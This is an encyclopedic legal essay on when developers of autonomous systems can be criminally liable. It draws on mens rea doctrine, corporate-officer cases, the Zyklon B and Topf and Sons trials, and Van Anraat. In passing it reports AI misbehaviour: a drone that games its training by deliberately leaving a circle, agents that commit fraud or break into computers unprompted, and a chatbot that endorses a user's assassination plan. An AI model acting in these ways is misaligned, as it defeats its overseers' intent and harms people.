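# Criminal liability of individual developers for harms caused by autonomous systems they built

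## What the law must prove to convict a person who builds a machine

In criminal law, developer liability means that a court punishes a person for harm that an autonomous system did, because that person helped to build it. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a human approving each one, such as a driverless car, a weapon that picks its own targets, or a software agent that books flights. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, trains, tests or approves the release of such a system, as distinct from the company that sells it and the user who uses it. Few legislatures have written offences specifically for developers, so prosecutors mostly use existing ones such as manslaughter, fraud and helping in another person's crime. A prosecutor must prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a victim who sues for money has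 to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. In most serious offences, one element is the defendant's state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea.

Suppose an engineer leads the team that writes the braking software for a driverless delivery van. A week before launch, her testers report that in heavy rain the van sometimes fails to detect a person crouching in the road. A fix would take two months. She reads the report and signs the release anyway. Five months later, one of the vans runs over and kills a man changing a tyre in a downpour.

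A prosecutor who charges her with homicide must first identify an act, and her signature qualifies. A failure to act is harder to punish. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have copied in part, an omission counts only if the definition of the offence includes it or another law imposes a duty to act. If she learns of the defect only after launch, she signed without the guilty state of mind that the law requires at the time of the act. The prosecutor must then find a legal duty to warn customers or recall the vans.

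The prosecution must also prove causation. The Code's causation section, which Open Casebook reprints, first requires that the man would not have died "but for" her conduct. If the charge rests on recklessness or negligence, the death must also fall within the risk that she saw or should have seen, or at least be the same kind of harm and not too remote or accidental. The man in the rain died in exactly the way the testers described. If the van's battery had instead caught fire in a garage and killed a mechanic, her signature would still be a "but for" cause of that death, but the fire would be unrelated to the risk in the report.

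### The ladder of mental states

Most of the argument in a real case would be about her state of mind. The Code defines four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Changing one fact at a time in the example shows where each begins.

A developer who leaves a defect in a self-driving van so that it will kill a man she hates acts purposely, because his death is her conscious object. Suppose instead that she wishes no one harm, but testers have told her that the van never detects a crouching person in rain. If she sends it out in the rain down a lane where she knows a road crew is kneeling, she acts knowingly, because she is aware that a death is practically certain. The Model Penal Code classes both killings as murder. It also treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge of that fact, unless the person actually believes otherwise. Leaving the test report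 unopened because she can guess what is in it therefore gives her little protection.

The original facts, where the van *sometimes* fails and she hopes for the best, amount to recklessness. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Code, a person is reckless if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the harm will result. Disregarding the risk must also be "a gross deviation from the standard of conduct" of a law-abiding person in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the defendant. Reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life. Recklessness is the mental state that matters most for developers because the Code requires at least recklessness when a statute names no mental state.

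To meet that definition, a risk must also be "unjustifiable". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state code modelled on the American one, uses the drafters' example of a surgeon to show that even a substantial risk is not reckless if the person takes it for a proper purpose. If floods had cut off a hospital and only the vans could get blood to it, the engineer could sign the same release with the same report on her desk and commit no crime.

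California's courts have dealt with something close to an autonomous system in a case about dogs. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to AI and criminal liability for practising lawyers, recounts the case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or other animals, or run out of control, about thirty times. People had told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court held that the charge required awareness that she was endangering another person's life, not awareness that death was probable. She did not have to foresee the particular attack to be guilty. The earlier incidents counted heavily against her, and few developers will have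 had such clear warnings.

English law also requires awareness of the risk. Crosby, a law lecturer at Teesside, traces this subjective test to *R v Cunningham* (1957). Cunningham had torn a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the coins, and gas seeped into the house next door. The jury had to decide whether he had foreseen that kind of harm and gone ahead anyway. In the early 1980s the House of Lords, in *Caldwell*, let juries convict people who had given no thought to an obvious risk. It abandoned that rule in 2003 in *R v G & R*, a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who had lit some newspapers, thrown them under a bin behind a shop and left, assuming that the fire would go out. The fire did more than £1 million of damage, according to e-lawresources' case summary, and the Lords quashed the convictions. A defendant must now be aware of the risk, and taking it must be unreasonable in the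 circumstances the defendant knows of. This test is easier to meet than the American one in that it does not require the risk to be substantial or the deviation gross.

If the testers instead send their report to a deputy, who files it, and the engineer never thinks about rain, she is not reckless in either system. She may still be criminally negligent. Under the Code, a person is negligent if she *should* be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and her failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. If any competent braking engineer would have asked for a wet-weather test, she is guilty of negligent homicide, a lesser felony than manslaughter.

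In England, the comparable offence of gross negligence manslaughter requires a risk of death that was foreseeable from what the defendant knew at the time, not from what they would have learned by doing their job. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist, on this ground in 2017. She had failed to look properly at images of a boy's eyes that would have shown a dangerous swelling, and he died five months later. By the same reasoning, an engineer who never tests a machine in the rain may be safer from prosecution than one who runs the test and reads the result, which would give developers an uncomfortable incentive not to test.

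Courts in Germany and many other civil-law countries divide the ground differently. They recognise a form of intent called dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, describes intent as having two parts, knowledge and will, and it is the will that separates dolus eventualis from negligence. Two engineers can read the same report. One writes to a colleague that a death or two is a price worth paying for the launch date. The other believes, foolishly, that the fix will arrive before the autumn rain. Both foresaw the death, but only the first accepted it, and only she faces a charge of intentional killing. American lawyers would probably call both of them reckless. (Lawyers also dispute whether dolus eventualis satisfies Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court.)

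If an engineer tests the van in rain, fog and snow and meets every standard, and the van then kills someone in a way that no specialist had thought of, the engineer has committed no crime. Sachoulidou connects this outcome with the doctrine of permissible risk, which holds that a society that allows a useful but dangerous activity accepts the risk that remains when everyone has taken proper care. The doctrine's supporters regard this as the right outcome, even though the victim's family may get nothing from the criminal courts.

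### Accomplices, innocent agents and tools

So far this section has treated the engineer as the principal, the person who commits the offence. If a customer buys the van and deliberately drives it at a crowd, the customer is the principal, and the engineer is at most an accomplice who aided the crime. Courts disagree about whether an accomplice must want the crime to happen or need only know about it.

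An older rule covers cases in which the person who carries out the act is not guilty of anything. Someone who sends a child to steal, or hands a poisoned drink to an unsuspecting waiter, commits the crime through an innocent agent and counts as a principal. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, illustrates the rule with *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple; she ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. She did not know it was poisoned and was guilty of nothing, but Saunders was guilty of murdering the child. Archer, who had suggested the poisoning and supplied the poison, escaped liability for that death because he had agreed only to the killing of the wife.

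Most developers will not meet the rule's requirements. According to the textbook chapter *§ 30.09 Model Penal Code*, the defendant must have the mental state for the crime and must also *cause* the innocent party to act, by manipulating or otherwise using that party. A programmer who writes a trading agent to defraud investors meets both requirements, but would meet neither if the agent started committing fraud on its own.

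A court does not strictly need the idea of an agent when dealing with a machine, because the machine is a tool. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, states that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Weigend explains why in *Forms of Robot Liability*. Today's robots do not make free decisions in the sense that blame requires, and they cannot connect a punishment with something they did earlier. Companies are not human either, but their managers can respond to the threat of a fine and compensate the victims.

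Some scholars disagree. Weigend considers Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder's argument the most sophisticated on that side. They hold that free will is something society attributes to people rather than a fact about them, so a criminal court could convict a robot if people came to treat robots as equals who can break a norm. Weigend concedes that nobody can disprove this prediction. Convicting a robot would be of little use in prosecuting developers, though, and might even let them blame the robot instead.

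An accomplice's guilt depends on somebody else's offence, and a machine treated as a tool cannot commit one. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot on the Replika app had told him his plan was wise. Chail was the principal, and Krook argues that a human who had said the same to him would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But if an AI agent carries out a fraud that no human intended, there is no principal for the developer to have aided, and the prosecutor must prove that the developer committed an offence directly.

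*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises three models of criminal liability for offences involving AI, which the Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy set out in 2010. In perpetration via another, the AI is an innocent agent and the programmer or user is the offender. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, a programmer is liable for an offence that was a natural and probable result of the program, even if the program had another purpose. Direct liability treats the AI itself as the offender, which Kingston finds easiest to imagine for offences that need no mens rea, such as speeding. The natural-probable-consequence model would cover most developers, but it is also the weakest of the three. American courts developed it for accomplices who knew that a criminal scheme was under way, and a programmer with a lawful product has no such knowledge.

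### Why developers are hard to reach

The van engineer is easier to prosecute than most developers because she alone signed, she had the report, and the death matched it. Real systems seldom leave such a record. *AI and the Law* lists the people who may be involved in one: the model's developer, the supplier of data to train or adjust it, the programmer who builds it into another product, the seller, and the user. Each contributes something, but no single contribution looks like a crime, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. Weigend adds that a company under investigation is unlikely to help the police find the culprit among its own staff.

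A person can be convicted even when several people contributed to the harm. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers whose company had kept selling a leather spray after customers reported breathing trouble. The managers had decided together against a recall, and none could escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him. This reasoning applies more easily to a release committee than to forty engineers who each changed a few files, because the managers were directors who made their decision at a meeting with minutes.

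A long gap between the design and the harm also causes difficulty, because in those months or years other people may retrain the system, connect it to new tools or use it for work that the designer never considered. Sachoulidou suggests that manufacturers might have a duty to monitor a product after sale, particularly one that they keep updating. She also cites the criminal lawyer Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi's view that a person with a legal duty to supervise the system's learning and to interrupt it should not escape liability. Such duties would help prosecutors with the omission problem if the supervisor had real control and enough time to use it.

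The hardest obstacle is that nobody may be able to explain why a system acted as it did. Weigend repeats an anecdote about an experimental drone that engineers trained to stay inside a circle. Whenever it flew out, it shut down and someone carried it back in. The drone learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge, because it would then be carried back. The engineers could work out what had happened, but with a large model they may not be able to. *AI and the Law* notes that if nobody knows why a system produced an output, it may be difficult to prove that a given person's conduct was a "but for" cause of it.

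The same paper describes a hypothetical household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant while cleaning. According to the paper, the makers could not easily argue in a civil negligence claim that the injury was unforeseeable, since even very small risks can be foreseeable and the exact mechanism does not matter. Criminal liability is harder to establish. Sachoulidou cites the criminal-law scholar Susanne Beck, who doubts that an abstract awareness that a system might do damage is enough for intent. For negligence too, she would require that the particular defendant could foresee the harm in the concrete circumstances.

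Krook goes further and treats criminal behaviour that an agent develops by itself as a responsibility gap, in which serious harm occurs but no human meets the conditions for guilt. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. Krook says the developer is not liable under existing law because they did not foresee the behaviour. That seems too broad, because foresight in criminal law concerns the kind of harm, not each step leading to it. A developer who has watched an agent break into other people's computers in testing has foreseen that kind of harm, even if the next break-in uses a new method. The gap exists for the first incident of its type and should narrow with each one a developer reads about, though no court has yet settled by how much.

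An English expert on private law said in a Law Gazette report that, in most real examples, somebody's decision to use the AI causes the harm. Criminal courts apply a strict version of this principle. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who prepared a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when an adult freely chose to inject it and died. If a depot manager has read the rain warning and overrides the van's weather lock, the engineer will argue that his choice broke the chain of causation between her and the death. A developer can argue much the same if a user deliberately defeats the system's safeguards. The argument is weaker if the user was merely careless, especially if the developer expected carelessness.

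### The company and its officers

Prosecutors often respond to these difficulties by charging the company. In the best-known American attempt, Indiana tried Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. According to Just Security, prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money. The state charged the corporation, not any engineer, and the jury acquitted it.

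Corporate liability is separate from individual liability, and convicting one does not convict the other. Under US federal law, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Weigend mentions a second theory, under which a company is liable for organising itself badly, and Austrian law combines the two. Germany has no full corporate criminal liability; a draft law that came close failed in 2021. Critics object that fines hurt shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, and Weigend calls corporate criminal liability a product of pragmatism more than of consistent theory. He still thinks it could in principle extend to harm from a company's robots. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors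 for technology companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes.

One American doctrine allows individuals to be convicted without proof that they knew of any wrongdoing. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a small drug distributor in Buffalo that shipped adulterated and misbranded drugs across state lines. A jury convicted him under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, although it could not agree on a verdict for the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority held that the Act required no awareness of wrongdoing, and that Congress had preferred to place the risk on people who stand "in responsible relation to a public danger" rather than on customers who cannot protect themselves.

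*United States v. Park* (1975) showed that this liability could reach the head of a large organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with some 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him about it, but the rodents were still there at the next inspection. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court still upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

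Some penalties have been heavier. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two executives of an Iowa egg company after a salmonella outbreak, although there was no finding that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. Those sentences would have conflicted with section 2.05 of the Model Penal Code, under which a conviction without proof of any fault can count only as a "violation", which carries no imprisonment.

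For developers, the responsible-officer rule is severe but narrow. It applies only under statutes that do not require mens rea. One is the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers medical devices, including some diagnostic software, but not delivery vans. Liability also depends on a person's authority rather than on whether they wrote the code. A head of engineering who can stop the release of an insulin-dosing program can be liable under the rule even if she never saw the bug. The programmer who wrote the bug but had no say over the release probably would not be liable under it.

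## Poison gas suppliers and crematorium engineers

Authority over a product also mattered in one of the first trials of people who had supplied the means for a mass crime. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest-control firm that sold Zyklon B, a preparation of the highly poisonous gas prussic acid. Fumigators used it mainly against lice, but the SS also used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the UN War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, the prosecution accused the men of supplying the gas "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The SS men who released the gas were the principals, and the prosecutor argued that the three suppliers were accessories to murder.

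### The Hamburg trial

Bruno Tesch owned the firm. In a sworn statement held by Britain's National Archives, he said that it had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe and that he had acquired the last 55 per cent of the shares in 1942. The firm took orders for the gas, and the manufacturer shipped it straight to the customer. The firm also sent out fumigators and taught the army and the SS to use the gas. Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's second-in-command, was a Procurist, a position under German law that allowed him to bind the firm in almost any transaction. He ran the business whenever Tesch was travelling, which could be 200 days a year. Joachim Drosihn, a zoologist, was the senior gassing technician. He fumigated ships in Hamburg docks and checked that delousing chambers worked properly, including those in the Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück concentration camps.

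The judge advocate C. L. Stirling, legal adviser to the officers who made up the court, told them they must be sure of three facts: that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch and Stabenow had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He did not think they needed direction on the law. A former SS man and a former prisoner described the gassings at Auschwitz. Tesch's lawyer suggested that the gas might have come from another firm, but the prosecutor answered that Tesch had a monopoly in the region. Most of the argument was about what the accused knew.

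The most damaging witness was Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper. He said that in the autumn of 1942 he had found in the firm's files a report that Tesch had dictated after a business trip. According to the report, senior army officers had told Tesch that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was unhygienic, and had proposed killing them with prussic acid instead. Tesch had recommended the method he used on vermin, releasing the gas in an enclosed space, and had agreed to train the SS. Sehm said he wrote down what he had read and burnt the note the next day on a friend's advice. Two stenographers supported parts of his account. Erna Biagini remembered a travel report saying that Zyklon B could kill people as well as vermin. Anna Uenzelmann said that Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings in about June 1942, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was.

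Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer asked why such a careful man would have put a state secret in a file that anyone in the office could read. The prosecutor admitted that Tesch had very little direct knowledge of how the SS used the gas, so the prosecution relied heavily on evidence about the business. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and by early 1944 the camp was receiving nearly two tons a month. Stirling told the court that the real strength of the case lay in the kind of man Tesch was, since he "must have known every little thing about his business".

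In reply to the argument from quantity, Weinbacher's lawyer pointed out that killing people takes much less Zyklon B than killing insects, so the gas for even a million murders would hardly have stood out among the ordinary delousing orders. No witness had seen him read the travel report or heard Tesch speak to him about it, and Stirling acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Weinbacher knew. The prosecutor answered that a man who ran the firm for so much of the year had to read his employer's travel reports to do his job.

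Tesch's lawyer also argued that Zyklon B had a legitimate purpose, and that supplying such a product could be a war crime only if its necessary purpose was to kill human beings. Any maker of a dual-use product might make the same argument today. The court still convicted Tesch and Weinbacher and sentenced them to death, and the British authorities hanged them. The court acquitted Drosihn.

### Why the technician went free

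British military courts of the time gave no reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can be certain why Drosihn was acquitted. Stirling's summing-up points to Drosihn's lack of influence. He stressed that Drosihn was a subordinate, and asked whether there was any evidence that he could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz. If he could not, knowing how the gas was used could not make him guilty. Tesch and Weinbacher had both testified that Drosihn took no part in running the business. According to Drosihn's lawyer, the power of attorney went to the head of bookkeeping when they were both away.

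The officers may also have believed that Drosihn did not know about the gassing. He said he had never been to Auschwitz and knew nothing about the size of its orders, and no witness connected him with the travel report. But he had been inside three other camps, and he testified that he had once told Tesch about things he saw there that were contrary to human dignity. Tesch's evidence contradicted this. The admission was awkward for Drosihn, but he could have seen guards abuse prisoners without knowing that the SS was gassing them.

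Drosihn's lack of influence is the more likely explanation for his acquittal. The prosecution had no direct evidence of knowledge against either him or Weinbacher, but the court convicted Weinbacher, who could approve an order. Weinbacher's authority probably counted against him both because he could have stopped the deliveries and because running the office made him more likely to know what was in its files. His lawyer pointed out that nobody had charged Sehm or Biagini, whatever they were supposed to have known. They had no more power over the deliveries than Drosihn did.

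This does not give technicians general immunity. The charge was supplying gas, and Drosihn's work on delousing chambers did not help supply Auschwitz, so the court could have blamed him only for failing to stop his employer. If he had repaired a chamber in which the SS killed people, a prosecutor could have charged him with that repair, and who signed the orders would have mattered much less.

### The directors of IG Farben

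Two years later American judges considered the role of men further up the supply chain for the same gas. Degesch, which marketed Zyklon B, had an executive board of eleven. The chemical group IG Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch and filled five of the seats. Three of the five, Mann (the board's chairman), Hörlein and Wurster, were among the Farben managers whom the Nuernberg Military Tribunal tried. Prosecutors charged them over the use of the gas in the camps.

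The Nuernberg Military Tribunal accepted that Degesch had supplied the SS with large quantities of Zyklon B and that the SS had used it for mass extermination. It acquitted the three defendants on Degesch's board of this charge because it found that they had no real influence on the company's management and no significant knowledge of what customers did with the product. Gerhard Peters ran the company, and the board seldom met and received reports that were not very informative.

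Most of the tribunal's reasoning concerned what the defendants knew. It held that knowing how much gas Degesch was producing, and that large shipments were going to concentration camps, did not amount to knowing about the murders, because everyone knew that crowded camps with poor sanitation needed insecticide. Peters, however, learned of the extermination programme in the summer of 1943 from a man named Gerstein, whom a senior SS doctor had introduced to him. Gerstein swore him to secrecy under penalty of death and discussed with him how well Zyklon B would work. Peters testified that he had kept the secret, and he denied that any of the defendants knew.

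The Hamburg verdict seems only partly consistent with this judgment. Tesch's conviction fits, since three of his employees testified that he knew the gas could kill people or was already killing them, and the court could believe them. Weinbacher's looks much weaker. The case against him was that a competent manager must have realized from his own firm's business what the gas was being used for, but the Nuremberg judges refused to infer such knowledge from shipments alone. Weinbacher was closer to the orders than a director who attended occasional meetings, but that might not have been enough for those judges to convict him.

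### The engineers of Topf and Sons

Kurt Prüfer was an employee like Drosihn, but he designed the equipment himself. He worked for Topf and Sons, a family firm in Erfurt that made boilers, chimneys and cremation ovens. The Topf & Sons Place of Remembrance, a memorial museum at the firm's old site, describes his work in *Accessories and Accomplices within the Company*. Prüfer designed ovens with three burning chambers each for Birkenau, the part of Auschwitz that became an extermination camp. His colleague Karl Schultze handled the ventilation that the firm supplied for the gas chambers. Zyklon B needs a temperature of about 26 °C to evaporate properly, and the SS immediately adopted Prüfer's proposal to heat the gas chamber with waste heat from the ovens.

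In September 1942 another engineer, Fritz Sander, sent the owners an unsolicited design for a four-storey oven that could run without a break, in which corpses would slide down over grates and set fire to one another. He wanted a patent before a competitor had the same idea. In his letter, which appears in the museum's *Topf & Sons as Partners of the SS*, he describes the oven "purely as a facility for extermination". The firm never built it. Sander later told his Soviet interrogators, in an answer that Facing History & Ourselves reprints, that he had served his country as an aircraft engineer does in wartime, whose machines also destroy human beings. But aircraft can also fight other aircraft, while Sander's letter gave extermination as the oven's only purpose.

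The Soviet authorities arrested Prüfer, Schultze, Sander and the works director, Gustav Braun, in March 1946. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials* reproduces an interrogation from that month in which Prüfer said he had been to Auschwitz five times, beginning in early 1943. The museum counts at least a dozen visits to Birkenau. When interrogators in Moscow questioned him again in February 1948, he admitted that he had kept working on the ovens after he learned that the SS was killing innocent people. He said he learned this in 1943, but according to the museum's *Preservation of Evidence* he had known since the spring of 1942.

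Prüfer could also have stopped. He was the firm's only oven engineer, and its business with the SS depended on him. When he handed in his resignation over his low pay in February 1941, the owners could have let him go and dropped the camp orders. Instead they gave him a rise of 24 Reichsmarks, according to Pierre Hazan's *When business helped a genocide*, which also quotes the historian Rüdiger Bender's estimate that camp work made up only 2 per cent of the firm's turnover.

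Sander died a few weeks after his arrest. In 1948 Prüfer, Schultze and Braun each received 25 years in a penal colony, in Prüfer's case for aiding and abetting crimes against civilians and captured Soviet soldiers. Prüfer died there in 1952, and the Soviet authorities released the other two in 1955. Punishment had little to do with rank. One owner, Ludwig Topf, had killed himself in 1945. His brother Ernst-Wolfgang had moved to the west, where prosecutors in Wiesbaden investigated him for complicity and dropped the case in 1951. Heinrich Messing, a fitter, installed ventilation in a Birkenau crematorium in March 1943 and wrote "undressing room" in his service report where the SS used the cover name "morgue". Messing, a Communist whom the Nazis had once imprisoned, received a decoration for anti-fascism after the war. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Topf and Sons* mentions at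 least four fitters who travelled to Auschwitz and had to watch murders as part of the job.

The Soviet convictions are worth very little as legal precedent. *Post-Second World War Trials in Central and Eastern Europe* (Bílková, 2014) describes a legal order that treated law as an instrument of the Communist Party and, like other civil-law systems, gave case law only a limited role. *„Erledigung der Schmutzarbeit“?* (Hilger and Petrov), a study of Soviet justice in occupied Germany, estimates that military tribunals and the security ministries' special boards sentenced about 35,000 German civilians. Those bodies prosecuted Nazi crimes but also helped to suppress political opposition. A fair court would also question a confession that interrogators in Moscow obtained after nearly two years of custody.

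Sander's letter, the proposal to heat the gas chamber and a note of a telephone call about a "gas cellar" are better evidence than the confession because they do not depend on what anyone said in a Soviet prison. They would probably support a conviction of Prüfer in an ordinary court today. But *Realms of Oblivion* (Allen, 2007) recounts a Vienna trial that ended in 1972 with the release of Walter Dejaco and Fritz Ertl, two SS architects who had belonged to the team that designed and built the gas chambers at Birkenau. The 1948 case therefore shows that a state has punished engineers for their designs, but not that other courts would do the same.

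### The chemical trader

Dutch courts have examined the guilt of a supplier much more carefully. The businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq thiodiglycol, a chemical used in inks and dyes that is also one of the last ingredients needed to make mustard gas. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought the chemical in the United States and Japan from 1984 and sent it through companies in several countries. The first delivery reached Iraq towards the summer of 1985. By the spring of 1988 he had supplied at least 1,116 tons, about 197 of which arrived in the first year.

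Other suppliers had withdrawn under international pressure, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him alone. Its forces used mustard gas in the war with Iran and against the Kurds in northern Iraq. In March 1988 a gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed thousands of civilians.

Dutch prosecutors charged Van Anraat with complicity in genocide against the Kurds, alternatively with complicity in war crimes against them, and with complicity in war crimes against Iran. In December 2005 the District Court in The Hague acquitted him of the genocide charge, convicted him of both war crimes charges and sentenced him to 15 years. In May 2007 the Court of Appeal reached the same verdicts but raised the sentence to 17 years, although the prosecution had asked for only 15. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2009 but reduced the sentence to 16 years and six months because the proceedings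 had lasted too long.

The two verdicts differ because of what van Anraat knew. *Supreme Court of The Netherlands* (2009), a summary of the Supreme Court's ruling published by the Dutch lawyers' organisation NJCM, states that by 1986 at the latest he knew his thiodiglycol was going into poison gas and that Iraq would use the gas in its war with Iran. The charges covered attacks in 1987 and 1988, and he delivered more than 900 tons after 1985. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, it was enough that he was well aware that Iraq would use the gas "in the ordinary course of events". He did not need to know which town the Iraqi air force would bomb.

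Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group. According to the International Crimes Database, the supplier was first acquitted because nobody had proved he knew the chemical would be used to destroy the Kurdish population. The Court of Appeal noted that some international decisions require an accomplice to know of the killers' genocidal intention, whereas Dutch law requires only that he knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the crime, a test close to dolus eventualis. The court did not choose between the two tests because the evidence did not satisfy even the Dutch one.

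Van Anraat's motives did not help him, although the Court of Appeal assumed that he had no sympathy with the regime's aims and acted only for money. The court also warned people who trade in weapons, or in raw materials for them, to exercise "increased vigilance". But on the court's reasoning, a careless trader who sold the same chemical without asking questions, and really thought it was going into textiles, would not have been guilty.

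### An engineer with a dual-use product

Suppose an engineer works for a company that makes drones for finding lost hikers. She writes the software that recognises a human body from the air and steers the drone towards it without asking an operator. A foreign police force buys the drones, and its officers attach grenades to them and use them to kill villagers. The officers have committed murder, which she may have aided. These precedents would not apply to her if a drone had instead crashed into a hiker by mistake, because Tesch, Prüfer and Van Anraat all supplied people who meant to kill.

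When the company ships the drones, she knows only that a machine that finds people could be useful to a murderer, so her position is close to that of the Farben directors. A large order adds little to her knowledge, since a mountainous country may need many rescue drones. But a drone, unlike a tin of Zyklon B, may upload video to its maker. If she opens an error report and sees a grenade under the drone and a family running from it, she knows far more than any witness could prove Weinbacher knew. As with Van Anraat, a conviction would not require her to know which village would be attacked next.

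What she does after that matters most. If she has finished the software and never touches it again, the drones will go on killing without her. A prosecutor would then have to find that she had a legal duty to act, which is difficult. Suppose, though, that the police complain that the drones lose people under trees, and she corrects the fault. That is a new contribution, and she makes it with full knowledge. She would be in a position similar to Prüfer's when he worked out how to heat the gas chamber. (In courts that require an accomplice to want the crime to happen, she would still have a defence.)

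She could have refused to write the correction, so it would be a poor answer for her to say that she could not cancel the contract. That would be a good answer for a colleague who designs batteries for another product and hears about the killings over lunch, because he is in Drosihn's position. It would not help her much to say that someone else would have written the correction. Tesch was hanged even though his lawyer told the court that the SS would have achieved its aims without him. Under Dutch law, an accomplice's help need only have made the crime easier, even if the crime could have happened without it.

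The case becomes much harder if every customer receives the same software. A correction that helps the police hunt villagers under trees also helps mountain rescuers find hikers there. Tesch could have refused to supply Auschwitz and kept supplying the Hamburg docks, but the developer may be unable to withhold the update from one customer. The company's sales director probably can, by ending the police force's licence. If she shows him the video and he renews the licence, he has the kind of knowledge and authority that led the Hamburg court to sentence Tesch to death, and she has a much better defence than Prüfer had.

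## Sellers of arms and surveillance technology

A drone engineer's defense that she never wanted anyone killed would succeed in some courts and fail in others. International judges have mostly heard this defense from generals and politicians who sent weapons or men to another party's war. The judges largely agree on how much help makes a person an accomplice, but they disagree about what the helper must have known or intended.

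### How much help is enough

Under the usual definition, which comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, an aider and abettor gives practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, adds that the helper need not have any agreement with the perpetrators, and that the help may come from far away and long before the crime. A developer who finished work on a weapon years before soldiers misused it on another continent can therefore be liable.

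The help must have a substantial effect on the crime, although, as under Dutch law, it need not be a "but for" cause. If police use a program to decide whom to arrest and then torture those people, the programmer who wrote the ranking method has probably had a substantial effect on the torture, while the programmer who translated the menus probably has not. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have disagreed about whether this threshold applies there, although Coco cites persuasive arguments that it does.

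### Knowledge or purpose

Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's knowledge standard, a helper had to know that the help was assisting a crime and know the crime's essential elements, but did not have to want the crime to happen. In the case of Anto Furundžija, the judges held in 1998 that the helper did not have to know exactly which crime would be committed. It was enough to be aware that one of several crimes would probably be committed, if one of them then was. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and that country's government set up to try crimes from its civil war, also used a knowledge standard.

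The Rome Statute, the ICC's treaty, is worded differently. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who aids, abets or otherwise assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, which expressly includes providing the means. The purpose requirement resembles the Model Penal Code's rule for accomplices. On a strict reading, the provision does not cover a dealer who sells rifles to a militia he knows is massacring villagers if he sells them only for the money and does not care how they are used.

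Some scholars find this result so odd that they read the article more loosely. They argue that the dealer means to hand over the rifles and knows what will follow in the ordinary course of events, which counts as intent elsewhere in the Rome Statute. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, an ICC trial chamber took the stricter view that knowing one's conduct will help a crime is not enough. The purpose standard does protect a good deal of ordinary business. A telephone company in a dictatorship knows that the secret police use its network, but few people would want to jail its technicians for keeping it running.

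The purpose standard also protects helpers less than it seems to. Coco points out that the helper need not share the perpetrator's intent. Someone who deliberately helps a genocide need only know that the killers intend to destroy the group. Judges can also infer purpose from conduct. If the rifle dealer hears that the militia is having trouble killing people at night and offers it night sights, he will struggle to persuade a court that he cared only about the sale.

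An indifferent supplier may also be guilty under Article 25(3)(d), which applies when a group of people acting with a common purpose commits or attempts a crime and someone outside the group contributes to it "in any other way". The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. A supplier who knows of the group's intention therefore need not share it, although the treaty is known for requiring purpose.

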